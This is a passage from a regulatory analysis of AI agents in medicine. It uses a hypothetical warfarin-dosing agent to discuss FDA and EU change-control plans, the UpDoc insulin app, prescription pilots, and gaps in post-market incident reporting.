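An unknown tool can also be malicious. Nannini and colleagues describe a rule that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The warfarin agent reads patient records, and a directory would add untrusted tool descriptions to its input. A doctor approves the final dose, but nobody approves sending the medicine list to a stranger's server, so the agent arguably combines all three.

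The manufacturer could limit the directory to tools with a verified publisher and a fixed version, and have software test each one before use. The directory would then be nearly a closed catalogue, with an automated test for admission. The test would also need correct answers about the new antifungal drug, and a manufacturer that had those could give them directly to the agent.

### Control over timing

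Despite their different vocabularies, the three regimes give much the same answer for an untested order, a database update and a directory tool. They differ mainly over advance approval and hospital modifications. Those differences matter less for the warfarin agent's safety than whether somebody can stop a change long enough to test it. The manufacturer can do so for its own tool, and for a supplier's update if it has the right contract and a way to detect breaches. With detection alone, it would find out only after patients had received doses from an untested product.

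Lee and colleagues propose that the US and Europe agree on a common list of permissible software changes, each with its own tests and reporting thresholds. Their examples are recalibration, retraining within a fixed architecture, and changes to the architecture. A refreshed index or a downgraded drug warning fits none of these well, so a list for agents would also need entries for tools, documents and outside data.

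### A fixed catalogue, pinned versions and a doctor's approval

A manufacturer could reply that it can avoid most of these difficulties by closing the tool catalogue, keeping its own copies of the database and the index, pinning the foundation model to one version, and having a doctor approve every dose. Regulators could then treat the agent as an ordinary device.

This reply is largely right about change control. The agent can't use a directory, the hospital can't connect its genetic tool, and suppliers' updates wait until the manufacturer adopts them. Everything that legally counts as a change is then the manufacturer's decision, which all three regimes can handle. The orchestration layer has to enforce the limits, because a model might not follow an instruction in its prompt. Nannini and colleagues also want an agent's privileges to be controlled from outside the model.

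The reply is much weaker on premarket review, because an agent's behaviour can vary even when every part is pinned. Yagubyan's agents took different routes even with tools that never varied. Reviewers therefore still need evidence about rare routes and repeated runs, which they would never request for a calculator.

A doctor's approval adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose the agent skips the interaction check in one case in 500, and doctors notice half of these omissions. In a network with 100,000 cases a year, 100 patients would still receive doses that nobody had checked for interactions, although most of them probably wouldn't be taking a dangerous combination. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. The AI Act also requires human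 oversight of high-risk systems, so providing it doesn't subject an agent to lighter rules.

Requiring doctors to approve each tool call would be stricter but hardly practical. With four calls per case and 50 cases a day, a hospital's doctors would have to approve 200 calls a day, which would take 50 minutes at 15 seconds each. They would probably soon approve calls out of habit. A prominent notice whenever the agent had not consulted the interaction database would be more useful.

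The manufacturer could instead fix part of the route. If the orchestration layer always starts with the patient record and the interaction check, lets the agent choose up to three calls in between, and always ends with the dose calculator, the number of possible sequences falls from 5,461 to 85. This brings the agent much closer to an ordinary device, although it still writes its own queries and could omit the antibiotic from one.

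These restrictions all make the agent less useful. If the manufacturer updates its copy of the database every 13 weeks, a new warning takes six and a half weeks on average to reach the agent, plus testing time. A pinned model lacks improvements like the one newer models brought to Hyperscribe, and its supplier will eventually withdraw it. With a closed catalogue, the agent can't answer a question about the new antifungal drug, so it has to stop and refer the patient to a pharmacist.

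That loss seems acceptable for warfarin, because the task is narrow, the useful tools are known, and a pharmacist can handle the exceptions. An agent that helps to diagnose rare diseases would lose far more, because it may need a source that nobody thought to put in the catalogue.

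## Authorised devices and pilot schemes

Few manufacturers have an FDA-authorised plan for later changes, even for AI devices much simpler than the warfarin agent. In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and FDA authorised the first of these in the third quarter of 2023.

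### What the authorised plans cover

Dabek and colleagues checked each plan for four elements. They found a list of modifications in 90% of the plans, a protocol for making them in 83%, arrangements for notifying users in 74% and an impact assessment in 72%.

These figures probably measure what manufacturers and FDA disclose. FDA is unlikely to have authorised a plan with no protocol, but *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on principles for such plans, explains that FDA recommends making only a summary public. A manufacturer may therefore have written an impact assessment that hospitals cannot read.

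Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has identified. Timing is one simpler explanation, because FDA published its final guidance on AI plans only in December 2024, after two of the three years in the sample. Some manufacturers may also have planned no changes. The count doesn't show how often manufacturers used their plans, or whether patients benefited when they did.

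The best evidence on what kinds of change the plans cover is *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026. It covers 34 radiology devices with plans. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025 alone, so uptake seems to be rising. Most of the planned changes were retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. The public summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and gave no thresholds at which drift would trigger retraining.

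None of those common types of change involves an agent's tool catalogue, its retrieval sources or a language model from another company. Radiology accounts for 77.5% of FDA's listed AI submissions, so a plan covering any of these three changes would be unusual. Such a plan could still exist, because the public summaries are incomplete and sometimes wrong. For 9 of the 34 devices, the researchers had to resolve discrepancies between FDA's database and the device's own summary.

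Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, is an example of a plan in use. FDA authorised the plan together with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes a later update under that plan. The developers retrained the model and tested it on a locked dataset from patients who were not in the training data. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. Before release, the developers also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

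FDA's guidance recommends this procedure, and it worked because the developers could retrain the model themselves and knew which patients were in the data. The warfarin agent's manufacturer rents its model, so it can't retrain it and doesn't know which patients were in the data. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* adds that makers of innovative AI devices often can't predict, when they apply, what changes they will make.

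### UpDoc's fixed dosing protocol

UpDoc, an app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the cleared product most like the warfarin agent. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December, with a change control plan. The 510(k) application compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an existing insulin dose calculator, and FDA classified both as drug dose calculators.

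The app is available only on prescription. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes three parts: a web portal for clinicians, a mobile app for patients, and a cloud application. The clinician first enters a treatment plan, which specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target, and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. The plan also sets out what the patient should do about high or low readings and symptoms.

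The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, either by typing them into the app or by speaking or chatting with the "UpDoc Agent". This agent and a separate component, the "Clinical Service", make up the cloud application. The application calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings.

The application that FDA (2025) cleared also has limits on what it can do with the answers. Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, it can change the dose by at most 20% at a time. It can raise the dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but can lower it daily. Repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't mention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

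The conversation is mainly what varies from patient to patient, including how people describe their readings and how the software interprets them. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, concludes that the public documents support fixed tools and services, not a language model that freely chooses its tools or plans treatment. The consultancy thinks the main risk is that the model will extract the wrong facts or send them to the wrong place.

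A transcription error can still affect the dose. Suppose the clinician's protocol averages three morning readings and raises the dose if the average is above 130 mg/dL. A patient has three readings of 114, so the dose should stay the same. If the software transcribes one of them as 214, the average becomes 147 and the dose goes up, even though the calculation is correct. On a dose of 30 units, the 20% limit restricts the increase to 6 units. If the same mistake occurred at the next adjustment, the dose could reach 43 units, unless the clinician had set a lower maximum. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

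UpDoc's symptom lock has the same weakness, because it works only if the conversation software records the symptom. If a patient mentions feeling shaky halfway through a story about breakfast and the software doesn't record it, the patient might get a higher dose when the app should have locked, a failure similar to the skipped interaction check.

Even so, UpDoc's errors are much easier to test for than the warfarin agent's. The manufacturer can play thousands of recorded conversations to the software and compare the extracted readings and symptoms with a correct list. The manufacturer can also test the dose calculation separately, since the same inputs always produce the same dose. The warfarin agent can't be split up this way, because its model decides both what to look up and what to do with the results.

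The company performed no clinical testing for the 510(k). It submitted tests of the software and its cybersecurity, a risk analysis, and studies in which patients and clinicians tried to carry out the critical tasks. The public summaries contain no error rate for the conversation software and no results from repeated runs. But FDA warns on its list of AI-enabled devices that such summaries omit most of what an applicant may submit, so the company may well have collected both.

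UpDoc's founders led an earlier randomised trial at Stanford of a voice-based system for managing insulin. According to Innolitics, the trial ran from March 2021 to December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, which UpDoc was reportedly using by 2024. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence about adjusting insulin by voice under a protocol than about how well a newer language model understands patients.

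### Changes that UpDoc may make

UpDoc's plan is unusually informative because FDA published examples of each type of change:

| Type of change | Examples in the plan |
|---|---|
| Default settings and definitions | A different default target for fasting glucose, the number of readings to average, or the highest dose a clinician can configure |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, or dosing ranges that follow updated clinical guidelines |
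| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting before meals, or sliding scales that link the dose to the latest reading |
| User interface | Instructions in Spanish or Mandarin, or a new dashboard for clinicians |
| Ways of entering data | A new glucose monitor, Apple HealthKit, or voice commands |

The dosing features are the most ambitious changes on the list, but they are less surprising given that d-Nav, which FDA cleared earlier, already offers carbohydrate counting. FDA was partly agreeing to let UpDoc match that device. Every change must preserve the fixed dosing logic and pass all the automated tests. Readings from a new data source must exactly match the values that patients would have entered by hand.

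A new glucose monitor or a connection to HealthKit is the closest thing in the plan to a new tool. It resembles replacing the warfarin agent's interaction database with another that supplies the same information. But the manufacturer connects the new source, and UpDoc's model doesn't decide whether to consult it. Under the plan, updates to clinical guidelines can also reach patients without retrieval, because the company can convert the new advice into dosing ranges and test them first.

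The plan has no category for a new language model or revised prompts. If the company wanted to replace its model, it would have to decide whether the ordinary rules required a new 510(k). An unannounced update by the model's supplier would put the company in the same position as the warfarin agent's manufacturer. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that FDA's discussion paper leaves open how to handle such updates.

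UpDoc's description of its product is broader than the clearance. Its press release (UpDoc, 2026), which announces initial deployments at hospitals including Cleveland Clinic, describes a platform that spots a patient's rising glucose, adjusts the insulin, triggers a follow-up test and records everything in the hospital's system. The cleared indications cover insulin instructions and don't mention ordering tests. Some of the other functions may not need clearance, but a hospital shouldn't assume that FDA has reviewed all of them.

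### Whether UpDoc uses generative AI

UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had obtained clearance for the first medical software with "patient-facing large language models". In September, however, MedTech Dive quoted a spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, as saying that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. The same article said that UpDoc uses agentic AI.

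FDA's database resolves part of this conflict by confirming that the clearance exists and covers a product with a conversational agent. But neither the decision summary nor the company's published 510(k) summary uses the terms "language model" or "generative AI", so FDA's public documents don't confirm what kind of software runs the conversation.

The evidence that UpDoc's device uses a language model comes from the company and from indirect sources. Innolitics, a consultancy, cites a 2024 news report that UpDoc's technology used GPT-4 and models from Google. It also cites patents that describe a language model collecting information for a fixed dosing algorithm. In June, Innolitics still thought the announcement might refer to a newer clearance that FDA had not yet published. By August, it was treating the December clearance as the one with the language model. The law firm Steptoe interprets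 the announcement the same way in its newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*, and says the model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the doses.

Two explanations could plausibly reconcile the statements. Officials may classify UpDoc by its regulated function, a conventional dose calculation, and therefore not count it as a generative AI device. Or they may have relied on records that don't identify language models. FDA compiles its public list of AI devices mainly by searching summaries for AI-related terms, a method that can easily miss a product whose summary uses the term "Conversation Service". In July 2025, the agency said only that it would explore ways to tag devices containing foundation models.

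The definition of "generative" also matters. Ruiz, Lotter and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data, but none with a language model. The spokesperson presumably meant something narrower by "generative" than using AI to generate data.

UpDoc very probably contains a language model, so the statement that FDA has authorised no device using generative AI is probably wrong if it means any use. It could still be right about devices in which generative AI makes the medical decision. A doctor choosing between products can't tell from FDA's database how each one uses generative AI, which is a good reason for the agency to start tagging them.

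### Products that retrieve documents

UpDoc's model gathers information from patients, whereas the warfarin agent also has to search for medical evidence. Prof. Valmed, a German company's product authorised in Europe, is closer to the warfarin agent in this respect. It uses a language model to answer health professionals' questions from a curated collection of medical documents. It has a CE mark as a class IIb device under the MDR. The mark shows that the manufacturer has declared the product compliant with EU law.

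The warfarin agent is assumed to be in the same class. The certification shows that a notified body can accept a medical product whose answers depend on what it retrieves, provided the manufacturer controls the collection, but not that it would accept an agent that also chose calculators, queried patient records and worked out a dose.

Outsiders can learn much less about such a product than about UpDoc. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices. The maker of a class IIb product therefore doesn't have to publish how often its document collection changes, which language model it uses, how many times it repeated each test question, or which updates its notified body agreed to. Another manufacturer would need these facts to follow its example.

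The UK's medicines regulator has examined retrieval through its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies and officials work out how to test difficult products before the usual assessment. The first group of products included AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which uses retrieval to answer clinicians' questions from clinical guidelines. Taking part does not authorise a product, and the company must still meet the ordinary requirements before selling it as a device.

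A sandbox could still help to answer questions that certification does not answer publicly. For a guideline search, the regulator could ask the company to run the same questions before and after an update to the index, remove the correct document to see whether the software reports that it has no answer, and include an old version to see which one it cites. A manufacturer could later include those tests in its application. They would address the danger of the 2021 warfarin protocol much more directly than a general test of medical knowledge.

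### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with the company Doctronic in which AI autonomously refills prescriptions for real patients. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) calls it the first in the nation. The pilot runs outside ordinary device review.

Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than choosing a dose, because a doctor has already selected the drug. The software mainly has to check whether the patient can safely continue or needs to see a clinician. But if the warfarin patient asked for more of her usual tablets the day after she started the antibiotic, a system that only checked her existing prescription would renew a dose that had become dangerous.

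The limits on what the system can do in such a pilot therefore matter more than whether it is called "autonomous". A system that only renews a short list of low-risk drugs at the same dose, and refers every unusual answer to a doctor, has few opportunities to make a bad choice. A system that could search for evidence and change the dose would need far more testing. In either case, software outside the language model should enforce the limits, as UpDoc does with its dosing limits.

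Utah's agreement to the pilot is little evidence of what FDA would accept. A state can relax its own rules on who may renew a prescription, but it can't exempt software from federal device law. The federal exclusion for decision support also wouldn't obviously cover a system that renews prescriptions without a professional's review.

A pilot can provide evidence that no benchmark can, such as what patients leave out when they ask for a refill, but it needs many cases to show that dangerous mistakes are rare. If doctors check the first 250 renewals in a group of drugs and find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. At that rate, the system would make 1,200 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 renewals handled without a doctor's review.

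FDA has its own pilot, called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). According to MedTech Dive, it exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, and it includes products based on generative AI. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

TEMPO is better evidence of FDA's attitude than Utah's pilot, because FDA itself agreed to it. But the products in the scheme are not authorised devices. Their makers have permission to gather evidence, and FDA has not yet decided whether the products are safe and effective enough to authorise.

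### How far these cases generalise

FDA's clearance of UpDoc shows that the agency will accept a conversational agent in a dosing product in at least one case. The law firm Hooper Lundy, in *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM* (2026), takes the clearance as a sign that FDA is willing to authorise certain clinical AI tools. That is reasonable, especially since FDA allowed the 510(k) route and didn't require a clinical trial.

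For the warfarin agent, UpDoc suggests going further than fixing part of the route. The doctor would choose a dosing protocol for each patient, and the model would only collect the facts. The manufacturer could then make a much more convincing comparison with an existing calculator.

None of the authorised products described here lets a model find its own tools in an open directory. More clearances of products like UpDoc, which follows a fixed dosing protocol, would be good evidence about such protocols but would not show that FDA accepts open-ended tool choice. The cases in Europe and the UK usefully add retrieval from documents that the manufacturer selects.

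FDA's 510(k) database lists only the devices it has cleared, so a failed application leaves no entry, and many companies avoid applying in the first place. The absence of a clearance therefore does not prove that FDA would refuse one. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were staying at the margins of what FDA regulates, in areas such as administration. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. The diabetes company Dexcom, for instance, added AI-generated wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors and said that this needed no premarket submission.

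Companies are preparing more ambitious products for FDA review. In late November 2026, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the designation for software that drafts radiology reports, and MedTech Dive lists similar products from Aidoc and others. A breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with FDA and priority in review. It doesn't allow the company to sell the product, and the company may still fail to show that the device works.

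Even full authorisation is limited evidence of safety in everyday use. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices had links to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three using outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The other devices may still be safe, since many only measure something on a scan and their makers can test them against a correct answer. The lack of outcome data is more serious for a product that changes a patient's medication.

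Steptoe expects later companies to let the model decide a little more with each product they submit. The 510(k) route makes this possible because a new device only needs to resemble one already on the market. UpDoc resembled d-Nav but added conversation. Another company could compare its product with UpDoc and let the model decide which follow-up questions to ask, and a third could let it choose which guideline to consult. Each step might look small, but the last product could be very different from d-Nav. FDA can stop this at any step by finding that the new technology raises different questions of safety, but only if its reviewers know what the model is allowed to decide.

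## Post-market surveillance and what it misses

Few AI devices go on sale with evidence about patient outcomes, so regulators depend on manufacturers and hospitals to report what goes wrong afterwards. The US reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. It works best when a device visibly fails, but a wrong dose from an agent may look reasonable.

### Who must report what

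In the United States, medical device manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report certain events to FDA or to the manufacturer. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that a manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The cause can be a fault, poor design, bad labelling or a user's mistake. A hospital must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody.

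Besides incident reports, Articles 83 to 86 of the MDR require the manufacturer to actively collect data throughout the device's life, following a written plan, and to summarise what it finds. For a class IIb device such as the warfarin agent, the summary is an annual safety report, which must include an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often.

Article 87 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, including those that might have led to serious harm but didn't. Under Article 88, they must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. Article 89 requires them to investigate serious incidents and to send users a field safety notice when they take corrective action. Under the MDR, governments need only encourage doctors and patients to report incidents, although national laws may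 go further.

The AI Act adds its own duties, which reach medical devices in August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines serious incidents to include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers of most high-risk systems must report all of these, but the Commission's *Article 73* page limits reporting for medical devices to the fundamental rights breaches. If the warfarin agent proposed worse doses for one ethnic group, its manufacturer might have to report discrimination under the AI Act. If a wrong dose caused a bleed, the manufacturer would report it only to the device authorities.

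| | US device reporting | MDR | AI Act, for medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals | Manufacturers | Providers |
| What they must report | Deaths, serious injuries and, for manufacturers and importers, dangerous malfunctions | Serious incidents, safety-related corrective actions and worsening trends | Breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights |
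| Usual deadline | 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadline | 5 working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent substantial harm to public health | 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 days for a serious public health threat | 2 days for a widespread infringement |

Semedo and colleagues list post-market surveillance among the areas where the MDR and the AI Act diverge. The split is fairly clear, at least for incidents. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 treats this split as a way to avoid reporting the same event twice.

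Hospitals, however, may get a new duty. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. In the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. It is unclear whether the limit on reporting for medical devices also applies to hospitals. If it doesn't, the AI Act would require a hospital to report the bleed even though the manufacturer's duty comes from the MDR.

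The AI Act also requires providers to monitor how their systems perform in use. The European Commission's *Article 72* page says that, where relevant, this must include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". Suppose the hospital's warfarin agent reads summaries of patient records written by a separate AI program. If a new version of that program leaves out short courses of antibiotics, the agent's doses will get worse even though nobody has changed the agent. Article 72 would require the manufacturer to look for such effects.

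It is less clear that Article 72 covers the interaction database, which is not an AI system. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page refers to interaction with "other devices and software", but a recital helps to interpret the law and can't create a duty by itself. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could clarify the point there.

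Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act may never apply to medical devices. The amended Article 2, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts products in Section B of Annex I from both articles, and the proposed MDR revision would move medical devices into that section. Manufacturers would still have to report injuries under the MDR, but they would have no explicit duty to analyse interactions with other AI systems unless the Commission restored it through device law.

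### Incident reports and recalls of AI devices

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE, FDA's public database of incident reports. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched AI devices to FDA's recall records. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined recalls with MAUDE reports and European safety notices.

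| Study | Period | AI devices | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 2010 to 2023 | 823 | 943 incident reports, 91% of them classed as malfunctions |
| Lee, Kramer and colleagues | Recalls recorded by November 2024 | 950 | 182 recalls of 60 devices |
| Ren and colleagues | November 1995 to August 2024 | 903 | 43 recalled devices, and 179 European safety notices about 39 devices |

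Two products account for 594 (63%) of the 943 MAUDE reports. One identifies microbes from patients' samples, and the other measures blood glucose. Babic and colleagues stress that the makers of these products may be more diligent about reporting, so the counts don't show that the products are unusually dangerous.

Many reports omit basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 32% had no date. In 73% of them, nobody had recorded whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The categories can also mislead. Both of the reports classed as deaths contained statements that the device was not involved or that nothing suggested it was. In another case, a heart-scan analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result, and the maker reported an injury. The maker's investigation found that a human analyst, not the software, had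 made the mistake.

Recalls are a better sign of a real defect, because somebody has decided to act. Ren and colleagues found a median time from authorisation to recall of 458 days, or about 15 months. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research reported for all 510(k) devices. These findings are compatible, since one is based on devices and the other on recalls, and some devices were recalled more than once.

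Ren's data also suggest that somebody watching only public reports would often get no warning of a recall. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice that the researchers could match to them. Some of these recalls may have begun with the manufacturer's own testing, which would be a success for surveillance. The researchers matched records by manufacturer and product name, so they may have missed some reports or notices.

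Devices that appeared in both sources had a much higher recall rate, at 8 out of 16. This is partly circular, because a safety notice tells users about a corrective action, which may be the recall itself.

The studies differ on whether testing before sale prevents recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren's estimates are much less certain. A typical device with no reported safety problems had an estimated 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

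Manufacturers had recalled 2.1% of standalone software products in Ren's sample, but 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware. Standalone software, such as the warfarin agent, may be safer, but its maker can also fix a fault overnight without calling the fix a recall. Lee, Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that their count excludes such updates.

None of these studies reports separately on agents that choose their own tools, so they are much better evidence about the reporting system than about how agents fail.

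Outsiders can see even less in Europe. EUDAMED, the EU's device database, is meant to hold incident reports eventually, but the module for them is not among the four of six that became mandatory in May 2026. Those four cover companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance. The MDR entitles the public only to "appropriate" access to the incident module. Ren and colleagues had to collect safety notices from the websites of 18 national regulators, including those of Switzerland and the UK, and their search left out 11 EU countries. Safety notices also cover only problems that a manufacturer has decided to correct.

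### An outdated interaction record

Suppose drug regulators warn in March that a new antifungal sharply raises the INR of patients on warfarin. In June, the warfarin agent's interaction database still rates the combination "minor". A doctor prescribes the antifungal to the 74-year-old patient. The agent looks up her record, sends both drug names to the database and proposes that she stay on 5 mg of warfarin. The doctor approves. Eleven days later, she arrives at a different hospital with internal bleeding and an INR of 9.

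The agent made the right tool calls in a sensible order, so nothing in its behaviour looks wrong. The facts that would explain the bleed are spread among several people and companies:

| Who | What they can see | Whether they must report |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor | The bleed, the INR and the list of medicines, but probably not the agent's involvement | Only through the hospital, if it suspects a device |
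| Prescribing doctor | The proposed dose and perhaps the "minor" rating, but not the bleed unless somebody mentions it | Only through the hospital, if it suspects a device |
| Manufacturer | The trace, if the agent runs on its servers, but not the bleed | Yes, once it learns of the injury |
| Database supplier | A query with two drug names | No |

The emergency doctor has an obvious explanation for the bleed, because warfarin is well known for dangerous interactions. If the doctor reports the bleed at all, the report may go to the separate system for side effects of medicines, where nobody would have reason to ask which software proposed the dose.

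Suppose the prescribing doctor hears about the bleed and makes the connection, the hospital tells the manufacturer, and the manufacturer reports an injury to FDA. The public record would name the product, give a code for the type of problem and include a short account, such as "software recommended unchanged dose; patient admitted with bleeding". The code might be for wrong output or, since a doctor approved the dose, for a usage problem, the most common type among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied. Neither code would point to the interaction database.

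MAUDE reports have exposed weak reference data before. Most reports about the microbe-identification product describe misidentified organisms, and Babic and colleagues link many of these errors to gaps in its knowledge base. A laboratory can catch a misidentification by repeating the test with another method. But nothing about a 5 mg dose shows that it is wrong, because it would have been correct without the antifungal.

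The manufacturer can find the responsible tool call if its trace includes the database's reply. But suppose the trace contains only the tool's name and the query, and the supplier corrects the entry in July. When the manufacturer repeats the query in August, the database returns "serious". The manufacturer may wrongly conclude that the agent ignored a warning. It might rewrite a prompt that was working well without fixing the real cause, which is that the supplier takes months to add new warnings.

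Article 89 of the MDR restricts how a manufacturer may alter a device during an investigation, to preserve the evidence. The database supplier has no such restriction and could overwrite the evidence by correcting its mistake.

The AI Act would help somewhat. Its logging rule, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs that support post-market monitoring. Hospitals must keep these logs for at least six months, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Six months may be too short. If a recall came after 458 days, a hospital that deleted logs after six months would have lost those from roughly the first nine months.

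*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that even logs with tool calls and model versions are insufficient, because many failures arise from how people delegate work to AI and oversee it. In the warfarin case, such a log would show that the doctor clicked "approve", but not whether the doctor had read the "minor" rating or doubted it. Those facts would help a hospital improve its oversight, but the text of the database's reply would be enough to find the outdated record.

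### Facts missing from the reports

The FDA's report form has no field for a trace of an agent's tool calls. A good manufacturer might describe the calls in its written account, but it is reasonable to infer that most wouldn't, since a third of reports on AI devices don't even give the date.

Babic and colleagues point out that MAUDE doesn't show how often anyone uses a device, so nobody can calculate its failure rate or compare it fairly with another. Suppose FDA receives ten reports of bleeding linked to the warfarin agent in a year. If the agent handled 100,000 cases and hospitals reported every bleed, the bleeding rate is 0.01%. If it handled 20,000 cases and hospitals reported one bleed in ten, the rate is 0.5%, 50 times higher.

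The MDR's annual safety report partly fills this gap with its estimate of use. But the manufacturer of a class IIb device sends that report to its notified body, and to authorities on request, not to the public. An agent's manufacturer could easily count cases instead of estimating use, because every case can be logged. It could publish that count, and even the number of calls to each tool, alongside the number of reported injuries.

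Single-case reports also miss errors that appear only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells a healthy patient there is an 80% chance of disease. The software may be correct, since one in five patients with this result should be healthy. If it gives the same figure to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, the figure is wrong, but no single report would show it. A skipped interaction check is easier to recognise as a mistake, but one report can't show whether the agent skips the check once in 500 cases or once in 50.

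The MDR's rule on trends comes closer to solving this because it requires manufacturers to look at many incidents together, but it still depends on somebody noticing each incident. For the United States, Babic and colleagues suggest quarterly reports on significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions in which hospitals use it. They concede that patients' characteristics may change without the manufacturer knowing. A hospital's guideline index or a supplier's database may also change without the manufacturer knowing.

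### Failures that nobody reports

A supplier whose tool is not a device generally has no duty to report under US device law or the MDR. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems, not on ordinary database companies. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk are an exception. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that Article 55 separately requires them to report serious incidents.

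This gap is clear from the legal texts, but its effect on patients is an inference. Suppose three manufacturers use the same outdated interaction database, and each learns of one bleed. FDA receives three reports about three products, and each bleed looks isolated. The supplier is best placed to see the connection, but it may not hear about any of the bleeds. A contract could require the manufacturers and the supplier to tell each other about errors, and a sensible manufacturer would insist on such a contract.

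Errors that doctors correct themselves are even harder to count. Babic and colleagues imagine emergency department software that works so badly that doctors ignore it. Because they don't report a malfunction, neither the manufacturer nor the regulator learns that it is useless.

*Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) describes physicians at early-adopting hospitals who in effect become the AI's quality testers, working out where it is good enough and where it gives too many alerts. Vendors also appoint "champions" among hospital staff to help adapt the products. At the hospitals under study, teams may let AI detect strokes and send alerts but avoid its chat function for recording consultations between clinicians. A disagreement with the software could therefore leave no record in the system.

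This perspective article draws partly on unfinished fieldwork and gives no counts. It shows that staff learn about a product's weaknesses by using it, but not how often they keep that knowledge to themselves, so it is unknown how much post-market surveillance misses as a result.

Post-market surveillance could miss a large share of the errors made by a product whose output a doctor always reviews. Suppose the warfarin agent proposes a dangerous dose in 200 of 100,000 cases, and doctors catch 190 of them. At most ten patients are harmed, and regulators hear about ten cases or fewer. Reports of the 190 caught errors would have revealed the problem much sooner. Some of these errors are probably reportable in principle, since US law covers malfunctions that could cause serious injury if repeated, and the MDR covers incidents that might have led to harm. But the manufacturer can't report errors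 it doesn't know about, and US hospitals have no duty to tell it about a dose that a doctor corrected.

The manufacturer can close much of this gap by having its software record every dose a doctor changes and ask for the reason. Some changes will reflect ordinary differences of opinion, but a cluster among patients on the same antifungal would strongly suggest that the interaction database was wrong.

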